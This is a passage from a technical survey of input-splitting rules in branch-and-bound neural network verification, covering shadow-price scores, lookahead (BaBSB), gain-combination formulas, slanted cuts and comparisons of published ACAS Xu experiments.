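Take the neuron that computes 2x + 3y in the distance-and-angle example, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Its largest value is 27, and there is a short proof of this. Multiply the constraint x ≤ 6 by 2, multiply y ≤ 5 by 3, and add them up:

2x + 3y ≤ 2·6 + 3·5 = 27.

The multipliers 2 and 3 are the dual variables of the two constraints. The proof does not use the constraints x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 1, so their dual variables are 0.

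A dual variable is also a rate of change. If the upper limit of y falls from 5 to 3, the same proof gives 27 − 3·2 = 21. Economists call such a rate a shadow price. When a firm's steel supply is limited, for example, the shadow price of steel is the extra profit the firm could make from one more unit.

Solvers compute shadow prices anyway. *Linear Constraint Attributes*, in the manual for Gurobi, the solver Rubies-Royo and colleagues used, lists each constraint's dual value among the results. For neurons in the first layer, the shadow prices are the absolute values of the weights, and they predict the effect of a cut exactly.

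### Passing the rates from layer to layer

In deeper layers, the shadow price of a face of the input box accounts for only part of how a neuron's bound will move. Moving the face also changes the bounds of earlier neurons, which moves the upper lines of their triangle relaxations.

Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives

s = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.1), with x in [−1, 1].

The true maximum of s is 0.2, but the linear program gives 1.1, at x = 0.1. Since this point is well inside the box, the constraint x ≤ 1 has a shadow price of 0. Yet lowering that limit improves the bound, because it lowers the line that bounds ReLU(x) from above.

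To include this effect, let b be the position of a face, with larger b meaning a larger box. Let λ be the shadow price of the face, and let μ_t be the shadow price of the upper line of an earlier neuron t. That neuron has limits l_t and u_t, and its input is z_t at the point where the linear program reaches its maximum. The upper limit u of the later neuron then changes at the rate

du/db = λ + sum over t of μ_t · (p_t · du_t/db − q_t · dl_t/db),

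where

p_t = −l_t(z_t − l_t)/(u_t − l_t)² and q_t = u_t(u_t − z_t)/(u_t − l_t)².

The factors p_t and q_t are the rates at which the upper line rises at z_t when u_t rises or l_t falls, respectively. Only undecided neurons contribute to the sum. A similar formula gives the rate for the lower limit. Each layer's rates depend on those of earlier layers, so the verifier can compute them all in one forward sweep.

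For s and the face x = 1, λ is 0, μ is 2 and p is 1·1.1/4 = 0.275. Moving the face changes the first neuron's upper limit but not its lower limit, so the rate is 2 × 0.275 = 0.55.

### Scoring a cut

Halving a coordinate moves one of its faces to the centre of the box. With Δb for the change in b, which is minus half the coordinate's width, the estimated limits are

l + (dl/db)·Δb and u + (du/db)·Δb.

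The rule then gives coordinate i the score

L(i) = −(sum over hidden neurons of max(0, u) · min(0, l)),

using the estimated limits, and the verifier cuts the coordinate with the *smallest* score. A decided neuron adds 0, and an undecided one adds u·|l|. This product is twice the area of the neuron's triangle, so L(i) measures the total area of the relaxations that would remain after the cut. It is 0 only if the estimates leave no neuron undecided.

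In the example network, h4 is the only undecided neuron, with limits −1 and 1. Cutting x1 or x2 leaves both unchanged, so L is 1 for each. Cutting x3 moves one of the limits to 0, which makes L equal to 0. The rule therefore cuts x3 and finishes with 3 nodes, the smallest tree that any first cut allows. (A verifier that also bounded the output by linear programming would not need the cut. The triangle includes both lower lines, which together give the exact minimum of 0.4 at the root.)

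Like DPNeurifyFV's score, L(i) ignores how much each neuron affects the output. Adding the nearly irrelevant fifth neuron, ReLU(x1), changes the scores of x1, x2 and x3 to 1, 10 and 9, so the verifier again cuts x1 first. L(i) is also more sensitive to scale than DPNeurifyFV's score. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten makes it count a hundred times as much, because both of its limits grow tenfold.

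The published pseudocode also scores only one half of each cut. Consider a neuron that receives x directly, with x in [−1, 9]. The lower half, [−1, 4], leaves a product of 4, while the upper half, [4, 9], leaves 0. The score for cutting x therefore depends on which face the verifier moves, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. Scoring both halves and adding the results would fix this without solving any more linear programs.

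### A half-box is not a small change

A rate of change describes small movements, but bisection moves a face by half the width of the box. The function s shows how much this can matter:

| Half of the box | Estimated upper limit of s | Actual upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x in [−1, 0] | 0.55 | 0 |
| x in [0, 1] | 0.65 | 0.2 |

If the second-layer neuron receives s − 0.3, its input is never positive, but the relaxation leaves the neuron undecided at the root. Cutting x decides the neuron on both halves, but the estimated upper limit on its input is still 0.25 or 0.35, so the score counts the neuron as undecided and underrates x.

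If a cut changed the limits of the box but not the triangles, the old multipliers would still give a valid proof, so the new bound would always be at least as good as the estimate. But the triangles also change, so this guarantee does not extend to deeper layers.

The MOSEK solver's *Sensitivity Analysis* describes the classical method as computationally light but possibly misleading. It ties each shadow price to a "linearity interval", the range of changes over which the price stays valid. Bisection moves a face halfway across the box, which can easily exceed that range. Even within the range, an optimal solution may have several valid sets of dual variables. If two constraints both limit x to at most 1, a solver may assign the whole shadow price to either one, making the other appear not to matter.

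Some neurons also can't be decided everywhere by cutting one coordinate at a time. Hjort and Rezine's example is a network that computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs in [0, 1]. However finely a verifier bisects x and y, some box still contains points on both sides of the line x = y, so the neuron remains undecided there. At the root, bisecting either coordinate lowers L from 1 to 0.5 in each half. Cuts chosen with a good score can reduce the relaxation in such a case, but they can't eliminate it. Hjort and Rezine instead cut along the line x = y, which decides the neuron on both sides.

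### The test on ACAS Xu

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with a smear score on all ten ACAS Xu properties. The smear score used slope bounds for the whole box, as in ReluVal, and took the largest slope over the five outputs. Both versions ran on a single processor thread, with a limit of three hours per network. The node counts are totals over all networks:

| Property | Networks | Nodes, smear | Nodes, shadow prices | Time relative to smear |
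|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2, solved by both | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 2, including timeouts | 34 | 17,619 | 6,927 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808 (timeout) | 1,210 | under 0.68 |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

Neither version finished property 7. (One of the paper's tables lists 43 networks for properties 3 and 4. But a complete tree has an odd number of nodes, so 43 trees could not give these even totals.)

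The best evidence comes from properties 1 and 3, which hold on every network tested. Shadow prices reduced the average tree from 11 nodes to 4 for property 3, but only from 116 to 101 for property 1. Property 4 is too easy to verify to show a difference between the rules, which needed totals of 21 and 20 cuts across 42 networks. Properties 5, 9 and 10 also hold, and their trees had 22% to 40% fewer nodes with shadow prices, but each property was tested on only one network.

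Computing the rule seems to take little time compared with solving the linear programs. On properties 1, 3 and 9, the running time fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of nodes. Both versions proved property 1 on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out, so this result does not depend on the new rule.

The figures for property 2 overstate the improvement. The smear version timed out on four networks, and the shadow-price version timed out on two of the same four. When a run times out, its node count is the number of boxes the verifier processed in three hours, not the number it needed. The more useful result is that the shadow-price version solved two more networks. If the ratio of 0.56 compares total times, it solved those two in less than 50 minutes combined.

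The new rule also has an advantage on Property 2 because of how this verifier finds counterexamples. The published algorithm reports a violation only when it reaches a box on which every neuron is decided and the bounds, now exact, still include a forbidden output. Rubies-Royo and colleagues suggest that their rule did well here because it steers the search towards such boxes. The algorithm never tests individual points, so a verifier that evaluated the network at the centre of each box might find the same violations much earlier, and the rule's advantage could shrink.

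On property 8, which is false for the one network tested, the smear version needed 95 nodes and the shadow-price version 245, even though the smear version's average depth was greater (24.1 against 18.3). This happens because the search is depth-first, finishing one half before it starts on the other. A search that went straight down through 47 cuts would produce exactly 95 nodes, with leaves at an average depth of 24.5. So the smear version seems to have gone almost directly to a counterexample, while the shadow-price version explored more side branches at shallower depths. With one network and a search that stops at the first violation, this could easily be luck.

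The experiment isolates the choice of coordinate better than ReluVal's did, and it reports nodes as well as depths. But the slope of the single function f would have been a fairer baseline than the largest slope over five outputs. The experiment also leaves out the longest-edge rule.

### A linear program for every limit

The main obstacle to using the method is the time it takes to compute the bounds. In an ACAS Xu network, the first layer's bounds follow directly from the weights, but the other 250 hidden neurons need two linear programs each, or up to 500 per box. The largest have 255 variables and as many as 760 constraints. On property 7, the smear version processed 1,269 nodes in three hours, or about one every 8.5 seconds. The code was single-threaded Python, so a better implementation would be faster, but verifiers based on linear bounds can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

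Larger networks make this worse. Bunel and colleagues built some of their test sets from fairly small networks so that solving linear programs wouldn't take up most of the time when they compared branching rules. According to De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024), general-purpose solvers scaled poorly with network size, so researchers wrote specialised solvers for the dual problem. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced one suited to graphics processors. Together with a new rule for splitting neurons, it reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50 on robustness properties.

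A verifier can use linear bounds to estimate shadow prices with less computation. The backward pass also combines constraints using multipliers, though not necessarily the best ones, so its coefficients approximate the shadow prices of the faces. DPNeurifyFV's score uses such coefficients to estimate the direct effect of a cut. The score leaves out the movement of the upper lines, but a verifier could estimate that from the same backward pass, without solving a linear program.

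## Computing both halves before choosing: lookahead

Shadow prices only estimate how a cut will move the bounds, and the estimates can be far off. A verifier can avoid these errors by using lookahead, which computes bounds for both halves of every candidate cut before choosing a cut. Integer programming has long had a version of this called strong branching. In the full form analysed in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* (2021), the solver evaluates both subproblems for every candidate variable and then picks one.

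Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, applied the idea to input cutting and called the result BaBSB. For each coordinate i, the verifier cuts the box at the midpoint and computes a quick lower bound on f for each half. The coordinate's score is the smaller of the two,

score of i = min(left_i, right_i),

and the verifier cuts the coordinate with the largest score. The smaller bound is a natural choice because the proof needs both halves. (Akinwande and colleagues use the name BaBSB for a coefficient score.)

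### A bound from one backward pass

The quick bounds come from a formula that Wong and Kolter (2017) developed in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* to train image classifiers that provably resist small changes to their inputs. Solving linear programs during training would have been far too slow, so they set the dual variables by a formula instead of searching for the best values. This works because any permitted values prove some bound, even if it isn't the best one.

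This amounts to enclosing each undecided neuron between two parallel lines. If its input z lies in [l, u], both lines have slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin. The upper line is the usual one joining the ends of the graph, and it lies u·|l|/(u − l) above the lower line.

The backward pass is the same as for other linear bounds, except that it always multiplies the coefficient of an undecided neuron by u/(u − l). Let Λ_j be the coefficient that reaches the output of neuron j, and a_i the coefficient that reaches input i. Let b be the sum of the network's constants, each multiplied by its own coefficient, and c the centre of the box. The lower bound is then

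a·c + b − ½(|a_1|·w_1 + … + |a_d|·w_d) − (sum over undecided neurons with Λ_j < 0 of |Λ_j|·u_j·|l_j|/(u_j − l_j)).

Everything before the last bracket is the minimum of a linear function over the box. The last bracket accounts for the neurons with negative coefficients, which need the upper line.

The formula requires the intervals of the hidden neurons on the half being bounded, which the verifier computes with the same formula. Because the two lines are parallel, one set of coefficients gives both the lower and the upper limit of a neuron. For an ACAS Xu network, bounding one half takes about 1.3 million multiplications. Scoring all five inputs requires bounding ten halves, which is about as much work as evaluating the network a thousand times.

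### Three nodes on the example network

Wong and Kolter's formula would prove the example property at the root, because its fixed slope for neuron h4 is ½. To keep the rules comparable, the scores here use a slope of 1, as before.

The scores of x1, x2 and x3 are then −0.6, −0.6 and 0.4, so the verifier cuts x3 and finishes with 3 nodes.

Lookahead computes more bounds than its tree has nodes, though. It computes one for the root and six for the candidate halves, for a total of 7, the same number the smear rule needed for its 7-node tree.

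Lookahead also works in several cases that misled other rules. Adding the nearly irrelevant fifth neuron that misled DPNeurifyFV's score and shadow prices changes the lookahead scores to −0.6, −0.603 and 0.397, so the verifier still cuts x3. In the function where tuned slopes hid the input x, lookahead with Wong and Kolter's formula gives scores of −0.09 for x and −0.9 for t, so the verifier cuts x. Changing the units of an input or moving a factor between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't affect the scores, because neither changes the bounds.

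The calculations for rejected cuts can be useful too. The two halves cover the whole box, so the smaller of their lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the whole box, whichever coordinate the verifier cuts. The same reasoning applies to hidden neurons. In the shadow-price example, trying a cut of x shows that the second-layer input s − 0.3 is negative on both halves, so the verifier can treat that neuron as decided even if it cuts a different coordinate.

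### Combining the two halves

Bunel and colleagues mention the larger bound and the product of the two bounds as alternatives to the smaller one. Integer programming solvers usually combine gains instead, where a gain is the amount by which a half's bound exceeds the parent's. In the example, the gains are 0 and 0.3 for x1, 0 and 3 for x2, and 1 and 1 for x3. The choice of formula makes a big difference:

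| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | First cut | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller bound (BaBSB) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | x3 | 3 |
| larger bound | −0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | x2 | 7 |
| product of the bounds | 0.18 | −1.44 | 0.16 | x1 | never finishes |
| sum of the gains | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | x2 | 5 |
| product of the gains | 0 | 0 | 1 | x3 | 3 |

Multiplying the bounds fails because two negative bounds have a positive product. On the box that touches x1 = −3, cutting x1 always scores at least 0.18. Cutting x3 would complete the proof but scores only 0.16, so the verifier cuts x1 there forever. Multiplying the gains avoids this, because gains are never negative if the bounds never get worse on a smaller box.

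The product of the gains favours cuts that help both halves. It is the default in the integer programming solver SCIP, according to *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019). SCIP raises any gain below 0.000001 to that value, so candidates with no gain on one side can still be ranked by their gain on the other.

*Learning to Branch* (2018) studies weighted averages of the smaller and larger gain. In the example, such an average picks x3 at the root only if the smaller gain has more than two thirds of the weight. The paper also describes an integer program in which branching on three particular variables first gives a tree of size at most 8, but branching on them last gives an exponentially large tree.

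BaBSB's minimum has the opposite weakness to the maximum. It scores x1 and x2 equally, even though cutting x2 proves half the box and cutting x1 proves nothing. That doesn't matter in this example because x3 is better than both. But on a box where no cut improves the worse half, the minimum gives the same score to a cut that leaves one open box and a cut that leaves two.

Rewarding the better half without limit is also a mistake, because a bound only has to be positive. Cutting x2 gives a gain of 3 on its better half, when 0.6 would have been enough. *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (Shah and Dey, 2025) identifies the same problem in integer programming. Suppose a gain of 1 is enough to discard a subproblem, and one choice gives gains of 0.6 and 1.8 while another gives 0.9 and 1. Both choices discard one subproblem, but the second leaves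 the remaining subproblem much closer to being discarded. The product rule still picks the first, because its product is 1.08 and the second's is 0.9.

To fix this, they cap each gain at the amount needed. In the example network, capping at 0.6 changes the sums of the gains to 0.3 for x1, 0.6 for x2 and 1.2 for x3. The verifier then cuts x3 first, and x2 still ranks above x1 because cutting x2 proves half the box.

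Capping had mixed results in Shah and Dey's experiments. With the optimal value known in advance, trees shrank by 7% to 17% on three types of problem but grew by 38% on one type of knapsack problem, and the average over all 14 types hardly changed. Unusually, two thirds of the leaves in the knapsack trees were infeasible, meaning no solution satisfied the constraints. This can't happen when a verifier bisects a box, because both halves always contain inputs. A verifier can also calculate exactly how much gain it needs, while an integer programming solver often has to estimate this from the best solution found so far. Capping may therefore suit input bisection better than integer programming, but these experiments don't test that.

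### Ties and short sight

Ties are a real danger for BaBSB. Consider

f = 0.3 + 0.1t + |x + 0.5|, with t and x in [−1, 1],

where the network computes |x + 0.5| as 2·ReLU(x + 0.5) − (x + 0.5). The true minimum is 0.2. With the lower line at slope 1, the root bound is −0.3. Cutting t gives −0.3 and −0.2, while cutting x gives −0.3 and 0.7, so both coordinates score −0.3.

If the verifier breaks the tie in favour of x, it proves the half with x in [0, 1] immediately. It then cuts the other half at x = −0.5, where the neuron changes state, and finishes with 5 nodes. If it breaks ties in favour of t, the same tie comes up again on the half that touches t = −1, and the verifier cuts t forever. Breaking ties by the larger gain would solve this, and so would using SCIP's version of the product or making regular longest-edge cuts.

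The example also shows that lookahead is short-sighted. The first cut of x doesn't improve the worse half, but it makes the next cut decisive, and testing single cuts can't detect this. Shah and Dey report that full strong branching gives smaller trees than other rules, but that its trees are still 25% to 75% larger on average than the smallest possible ones.

The product score can also be short-sighted. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) constructs integer programs made of many small blocks. In each block, branching on one variable gives gains of 5.25 and 0.25, while branching on the other gives 0.75 and 1.15. The products are about 1.31 and 0.86, so the solver keeps choosing the variable with the more uneven gains. As a result, it can't discard any subproblem by its bound until it has worked through many blocks.

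### When the quick bound ranks cuts wrongly

BaBSB uses Wong and Kolter's formula only to choose a coordinate, and solves linear programs for the proof itself. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's quick bounds are quite loose by comparison, but expect them to be good enough to identify promising cuts. Uniform looseness would be harmless because only the order of the scores matters, but the formula loses precision in places where a linear program doesn't.

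For example, let

f = 0.1 + 2·ReLU(x) + h − h′, with x and y in [−1, 1],

where h and h′ are separate neurons that both compute ReLU(y). They always cancel, so the true minimum is 0.1. Here are the bounds from the two methods, with the smaller one where the halves differ:

| | Quick formula | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| root | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| after cutting x | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| after cutting y | −0.9 | 0.1 |

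The formula replaces 2·ReLU(x) with x, which can be as low as −1, so cutting x seems to help a lot. The linear program already keeps 2·ReLU(x) from going negative, so cutting x does not improve its bound. Its whole error comes from h and h′, and cutting y removes that error. BaBSB therefore cuts x first and then has to cut y on both halves, which takes 7 nodes instead of 3.

Scoring with the verifier's own bound would prevent this kind of mistake, but at a price.

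### What lookahead costs

With an ordinary rule, the verifier computes two bounds for each cut, one for each half. If lookahead uses the same bounding method, it computes 2d bounds for a box with d inputs and keeps the two for the chosen cut. Each cut therefore takes d times as much work, so lookahead saves time only if it makes the tree more than d times smaller. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so their trees would have to be more than five times smaller.

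A quicker scoring bound lowers this threshold. Suppose it takes a fraction r of the time of the verifier's own bound. Each cut then takes as long as 2 + 2dr ordinary bounds, so the tree has to shrink by a factor of

1 + d·r.

With five inputs and r = 1/100, the tree needs to shrink by only 5%. With the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image and the same r, it needs to be almost nine times smaller.

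For a verifier that relies on linear bounds, the advantage depends on how much computation each bound takes. If the verifier uses untuned slopes, its own bound is about as quick to compute as Wong and Kolter's, so r is close to 1. If it tunes the slopes over 20 passes, one untuned pass gives an r of about 1/20, and the threshold for five inputs falls to 1.25.

Graphics processors can make lookahead faster because they bound many boxes at once. Near the top of the search tree, too few boxes are open to fill the processor, so bounding ten halves takes hardly longer than bounding two. Once there are enough open boxes to keep the processor busy, the extra halves take the place of boxes that the verifier has to examine anyway, and the factor of d returns. This suggests using lookahead for the first few levels, where a useless cut also wastes the most work, and a quicker rule below them.

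A verifier can also save time by looking ahead only for a shortlist of candidates. Akinwande and colleagues describe such a rule for neurons, filtered smart branching, which picks a few candidates using a score that is quick to compute and then computes bounds only for those. A verifier could do the same with inputs. In the example network, the two inputs with the highest coefficient scores are x2 and x3. With these as the shortlist, the verifier would still find the 3-node tree but would compute 5 bounds instead of 7.

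### Ten times fewer nodes on ACAS Xu

Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSB on 188 ACAS Xu problems, using one processor core and a two-hour limit per problem. BaBSB solved 185 of them (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex solved 79.26% in two hours, and BaBSB reached that percentage in about a hundredth of the time.

BaB is a more useful comparison than Reluplex, which differs from BaBSB in its bounds as well as its cuts. BaB differs only in that it cuts the longest edge. On a subset of 20 problems, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many nodes as BaB and averaged 1.81 seconds per node, compared with 2.11 for BaB. These figures imply that BaBSB was more than ten times faster on the subset.

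Lookahead added almost nothing to the time per node because both versions solved up to 500 linear programs on every box to bound the hidden neurons. Scoring the ten candidate halves requires about 13 million multiplications, which take a processor core a small fraction of a second. In the cost model, r was tiny and the threshold was barely above 1.

The scoring only adds work, so it can't explain why BaBSB's nodes were quicker on average. One possible reason is that better cuts leave fewer neurons undecided, which makes the linear programs smaller. The two averages also come from different sets of boxes, so the difference may have little to do with the rule.

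A tenfold reduction is twice the factor of five that lookahead would need to make up for its extra computation if it scored with the verifier's own bound. So even this slower version might have saved time overall here, provided it chose dimensions at least as well. But the baseline is the rule that ignores the network, and a better baseline would leave less room for improvement. The node counts also cover only 20 problems, and the comparison doesn't separate true properties from false ones, for which luck matters more.

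The experiment shows that much of the gain came from choosing which input to cut, rather than from cutting inputs as such. BaB, which cuts the longest edge, did only slightly better than a version that always split the first undecided neuron, while cutting inputs with lookahead did much better.

BaBSB did much worse on other networks. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, it would have to bound 1,568 halves for every cut. It solved some of the easy problems but fell far behind an integer programming solver. Bunel and colleagues also built TwinStream, a set of 81 true properties of small networks that have only 5 to 25 inputs and highly correlated neurons within each layer. BaBSB and BaB did worse on it than every other method they tried. Choosing inputs better can't help much when cutting inputs is a poor way to tighten the bounds.

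### Looking two cuts ahead

Testing pairs of cuts would resolve the tie between t and x. Cutting x twice raises every bound to at least 0.2, while no pair that starts with t gets the worst bound above −0.3. But testing all pairs requires computing 4d² bounds in addition to the original 2d, for a total of 110 for each cut on ACAS Xu. If a quick rule picks the second cut on each half, the total drops to 6d, or 30.

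*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut for splitting neurons. The method shortlists 10 or 15 neurons, tries splitting each one, and uses an existing rule to choose the second split. One version counts how many other neurons become decided on each side, a and b, and scores the split as ab/(a + b + 1). A split that decides five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while one that decides nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8.

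To limit computation, Davis and colleagues used lookahead only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting. In the verifier Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, but the changes on the other benchmarks were much smaller. In alpha-beta-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead, their method solved at most one more problem per benchmark, and it was 15% to 24% faster on average on problems that needed splitting. The second step of lookahead therefore added much less in alpha-beta-CROWN than the first step did in BaBSB, although the two experiments involve different kinds of cut and very different networks.

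## Comparing the rules on ACAS Xu

Six studies have compared a rule for choosing cuts with a baseline rule on ACAS Xu. The last column of this table shows the baseline's figure divided by the tested rule's, so a ratio of 2 means the baseline needed twice as many nodes or twice as much time.

| Rule | Source | Baseline | Bounds | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal's smear score | Wang and colleagues | inputs in sequence | symbolic intervals | running time | up to 25 |
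| Shadow prices | Rubies-Royo and colleagues | smear score | linear programs | nodes, property 1 | 1.15 |
| Shadow prices | Rubies-Royo and colleagues | smear score | linear programs | nodes, property 3 | 2.8 |
| Lookahead (BaBSB) | Bunel and colleagues | longest edge | linear programs | nodes, 20 problems | about 10 |
| Coefficients of the linear relaxation | *ReCIPH* | naive and gradient-based rules | linear relaxations | subproblems, best cases | 10 to 100 |
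| Neuron coefficients (DPNeurifyFV) | *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* | not named | symbolic intervals with fresh variables | total time for proofs | 6.2 |
| Enclosure gradient | *Out of the Shadows* | gradient at the centre of the box | zonotopes | average subproblems | 13.8 |

The rules cannot validly be ranked by the last column, which would put coefficients at the top and shadow prices at the bottom. It is also invalid to multiply 25 by 2.8 and conclude that shadow prices are 70 times better than cutting the inputs in sequence.

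### Why the ratios can't be ranked or multiplied

A ratio depends as much on the baseline as on the rule. In the example network, shadow prices and lookahead both cut x3 first and produce the same 3-node tree. If shadow prices are compared with the smear rule, which needs 7 nodes, and lookahead with the longest-edge rule, which needs 15, their ratios are 2.3 and 5. A table of these two ratios would make lookahead look much better than shadow prices, even though both make the same cut. The longest-edge baseline also changes with the units of the inputs. Lookahead's ratio would be 1 if x1 were measured in a unit ten times larger, and 42 if the unit were ten times smaller.

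Multiplying the ratios would make sense only if the smear rule performed equally well in both experiments, but ReluVal used it with symbolic intervals and Rubies-Royo and colleagues used it with linear programs. These two methods leave different errors for the cuts to remove. The 25 is also a ratio of running times, probably from the best case, while the 2.8 is a ratio of node counts for a single property.

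Depth is an even worse measure, because a tree with fewer leaves can be deeper on average. If one of the two halves is proved after every cut, nine cuts produce 10 leaves at an average depth of 5.4, while a balanced tree with 32 leaves has an average depth of 5.

Running time depends on the hardware and on how many boxes the verifier handles at once. In *Out of the Shadows*, running the same verifier with a graphics processor raised the number of solved instances from 178 to 185 out of 186 and cut the longest time from 40.1 seconds to 6.9. Replacing the local gradient with the enclosure gradient added only two solved instances. When a property is false, bounding a thousand boxes together can also raise the node count, because the verifier may examine many boxes that a one-at-a-time search would never have reached.

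The studies also treat timeouts differently. Rubies-Royo and colleagues include unfinished trees in one of their totals for property 2. The averages in *Out of the Shadows* leave out instances that one of the versions failed to solve, which makes the weaker version look better by removing its worst cases. The times for DPNeurifyFV also leave out unsolved instances.

The papers also use different sets of problems. The competition's version of ACAS Xu has 186 instances, made up of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. DPNeurifyFV's developers used only the first 180. Bunel and colleagues used 188 problems but counted nodes on 20. Rubies-Royo and colleagues reported each property separately, on between one and 45 networks. A single instance can also strongly affect an average over all instances. With the enclosure gradient, one instance accounted for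 about a third of all the subproblems in the comparison.

### Better bounds leave less for the rule to do

The example network has so far used a slope of 1 for the lower line of the undecided neuron h4. Changing that slope can change the size of the tree, and at a slope of 0.5 no rule has anything left to choose:

| Slope | Root bound | Longest edge | Smear score | Coefficient score | Lookahead |
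|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 15 nodes | 7 nodes | 7 nodes | 3 nodes |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 9 nodes | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 3 nodes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 node | 1 node | 1 node | 1 node |

Lookahead's advantage over the longest-edge rule shrinks from a factor of 5 to a factor of 3, then disappears because the root bound already proves the property. The ranking of the other rules also changes. The bound is tighter at a slope of 0.8 than at 1, yet the coefficient score produces a larger tree. The lower slope reduces the coefficient of x3 from 1 to 0.6, so the rule makes one more useless cut of x2 before cutting x3.

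The experiments on DPNeurifyFV show that tighter bounds can greatly speed up the verification of real networks. Removing the fresh variables, which tighten the bounds, slowed the proofs by a factor of 31, compared with 6 for removing the splitting score. The factor of 31 is an underestimate, because the version without fresh variables proved nine fewer properties and its total time excludes them. Counting each at the 60-second limit would add 540 seconds to the total of 1,253.5.

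A smaller change to the bounding method also increased the running time. An earlier tool, NeuroDiff, gives fresh variables to the first undecided neurons it reaches. DPNeurifyFV instead limits the number of fresh variables per layer and favours neurons with wide intervals. Using NeuroDiff's selection rule in DPNeurifyFV raised the total time from 39.9 seconds to 56.0, with the same number of proofs. This 40% increase is larger than the difference in nodes between shadow prices and the smear rule on property 1.

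Bounds can also shrink a box without a cut. In the example network with slope 1, the verifier knows that

f ≥ 0.1x1 + 6x2 + x3 + 3.7.

At a counterexample, the right-hand side must be 0 or less. Since 0.1x1 is at least −0.3 and 6x2 is at least −3, this requires x3 ≤ −0.4. Every input with a larger x3 is therefore safe, and the verifier can trim the interval of x3 from [−1, 1] to [−1, −0.4]. On the trimmed box, h4 always outputs 0, and the new lower bound is −0.3 − 3 + 0.4 + 3.7 = 0.8. This proves the property without a cut, although the relaxation still uses the bad slope.

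In *Out of the Shadows*, this kind of trimming reduced the average number of subproblems on ACAS Xu from 1,611.2 to 651.5 and the longest running time from 32.5 seconds to 15.1. The average time rose slightly, from 0.7 seconds to 0.8, because trimming takes computation and most instances were already quick. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a similar addition to alpha-beta-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify. Clip-and-Verify removes parts of a box that are already proved and tightens the intervals of hidden neurons. On networks used to prove that a controller is stable, it more than halved both the problem size and the running time.

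The selection rule can still matter when the bounds are better. Both versions in the enclosure-gradient comparison used trimming, and their subproblem counts still differed by a factor of 14. A tighter bound removes the need to choose a dimension only when it is tight enough to prove the box, and a bad cut still doubles the work on the boxes that remain.

### What no choice of coordinate can remove

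All the input-splitting rules in the table cut parallel to the axes, but the boundary where a neuron switches on is usually slanted, because most neurons combine several inputs. DCut, Hjort and Rezine's tool for slanted cuts, takes each hyperplane from the linear bounds of an undecided neuron. Comparing DCut with ReluVal gives some idea of how much work comes from cutting only parallel to the axes.

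The max(x, y) network computes x + ReLU(y − x) on the unit square, and the property to prove is that its output never exceeds 1. The property holds with no margin, because the output equals 1 along two edges of the square.

However a verifier cuts x and y, one box always touches the corner (1, 1). Let its widths be p and q. The neuron's input ranges over [−q, p], so its upper line is p(y − x + q)/(p + q). Adding x and setting x = y = 1 gives the upper bound

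1 + pq/(p + q).

Both widths are positive, so this is always greater than 1 and the verifier never finishes. (Hjort and Rezine's printed formula for the bound drops a term when the lower limit of y isn't 0, but their conclusion is correct.)

If the threshold is 1 + e instead, with e > 0, the corner box passes once pq/(p + q) ≤ e. With the longest-edge rule and ties broken in favour of x, the proof takes 13 nodes for e = 0.1 and 53 for e = 0.001. Making the margin a hundred times smaller adds only 40 nodes because only the boxes near one corner need further cuts. Coordinate cuts therefore work well on this example when there is any margin.

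They do much worse when the bound has to be tight along the whole line x = y. Let

f = e + h − h′,

where h and h′ are separate neurons that both compute ReLU(y − x). They cancel, so f equals e everywhere. Suppose the line x = y passes through a box while x increases by m. The neurons' input then reaches at least m on one side of zero and −m on the other, and the relaxation error is at least m/2. The box can pass only if m is less than 2e, so covering the line takes more than 1/(2e) boxes.

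For e = 0.001, the verifier needs more than 500 boxes, whichever coordinates it cuts and wherever it places the cuts. Neither tuning the slopes nor solving linear programs with the triangle relaxation helps. The longest-edge rule needs 3,067 nodes. A single cut along x = y decides both neurons, so a verifier that can use the resulting linear formulas on each side needs only 3 nodes.

Two identical neurons are an extreme case, but the same geometry applies to other slanted boundaries. With five inputs, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface, so halving the width of the boxes along it can multiply their number by 2⁴ = 16.

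### Fewer pieces, but rarely less time

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. The percentages are shares of the instances in which DCut did better:

| | Property 1 (44 instances) | Property 3 (39 instances) | All properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer subproblems | 86.36% | 100% | 93.53% |
| lower average depth | 22.72% | 87.17% | 45.82% |
| shorter running time | not given separately | not given separately | 11.58% |

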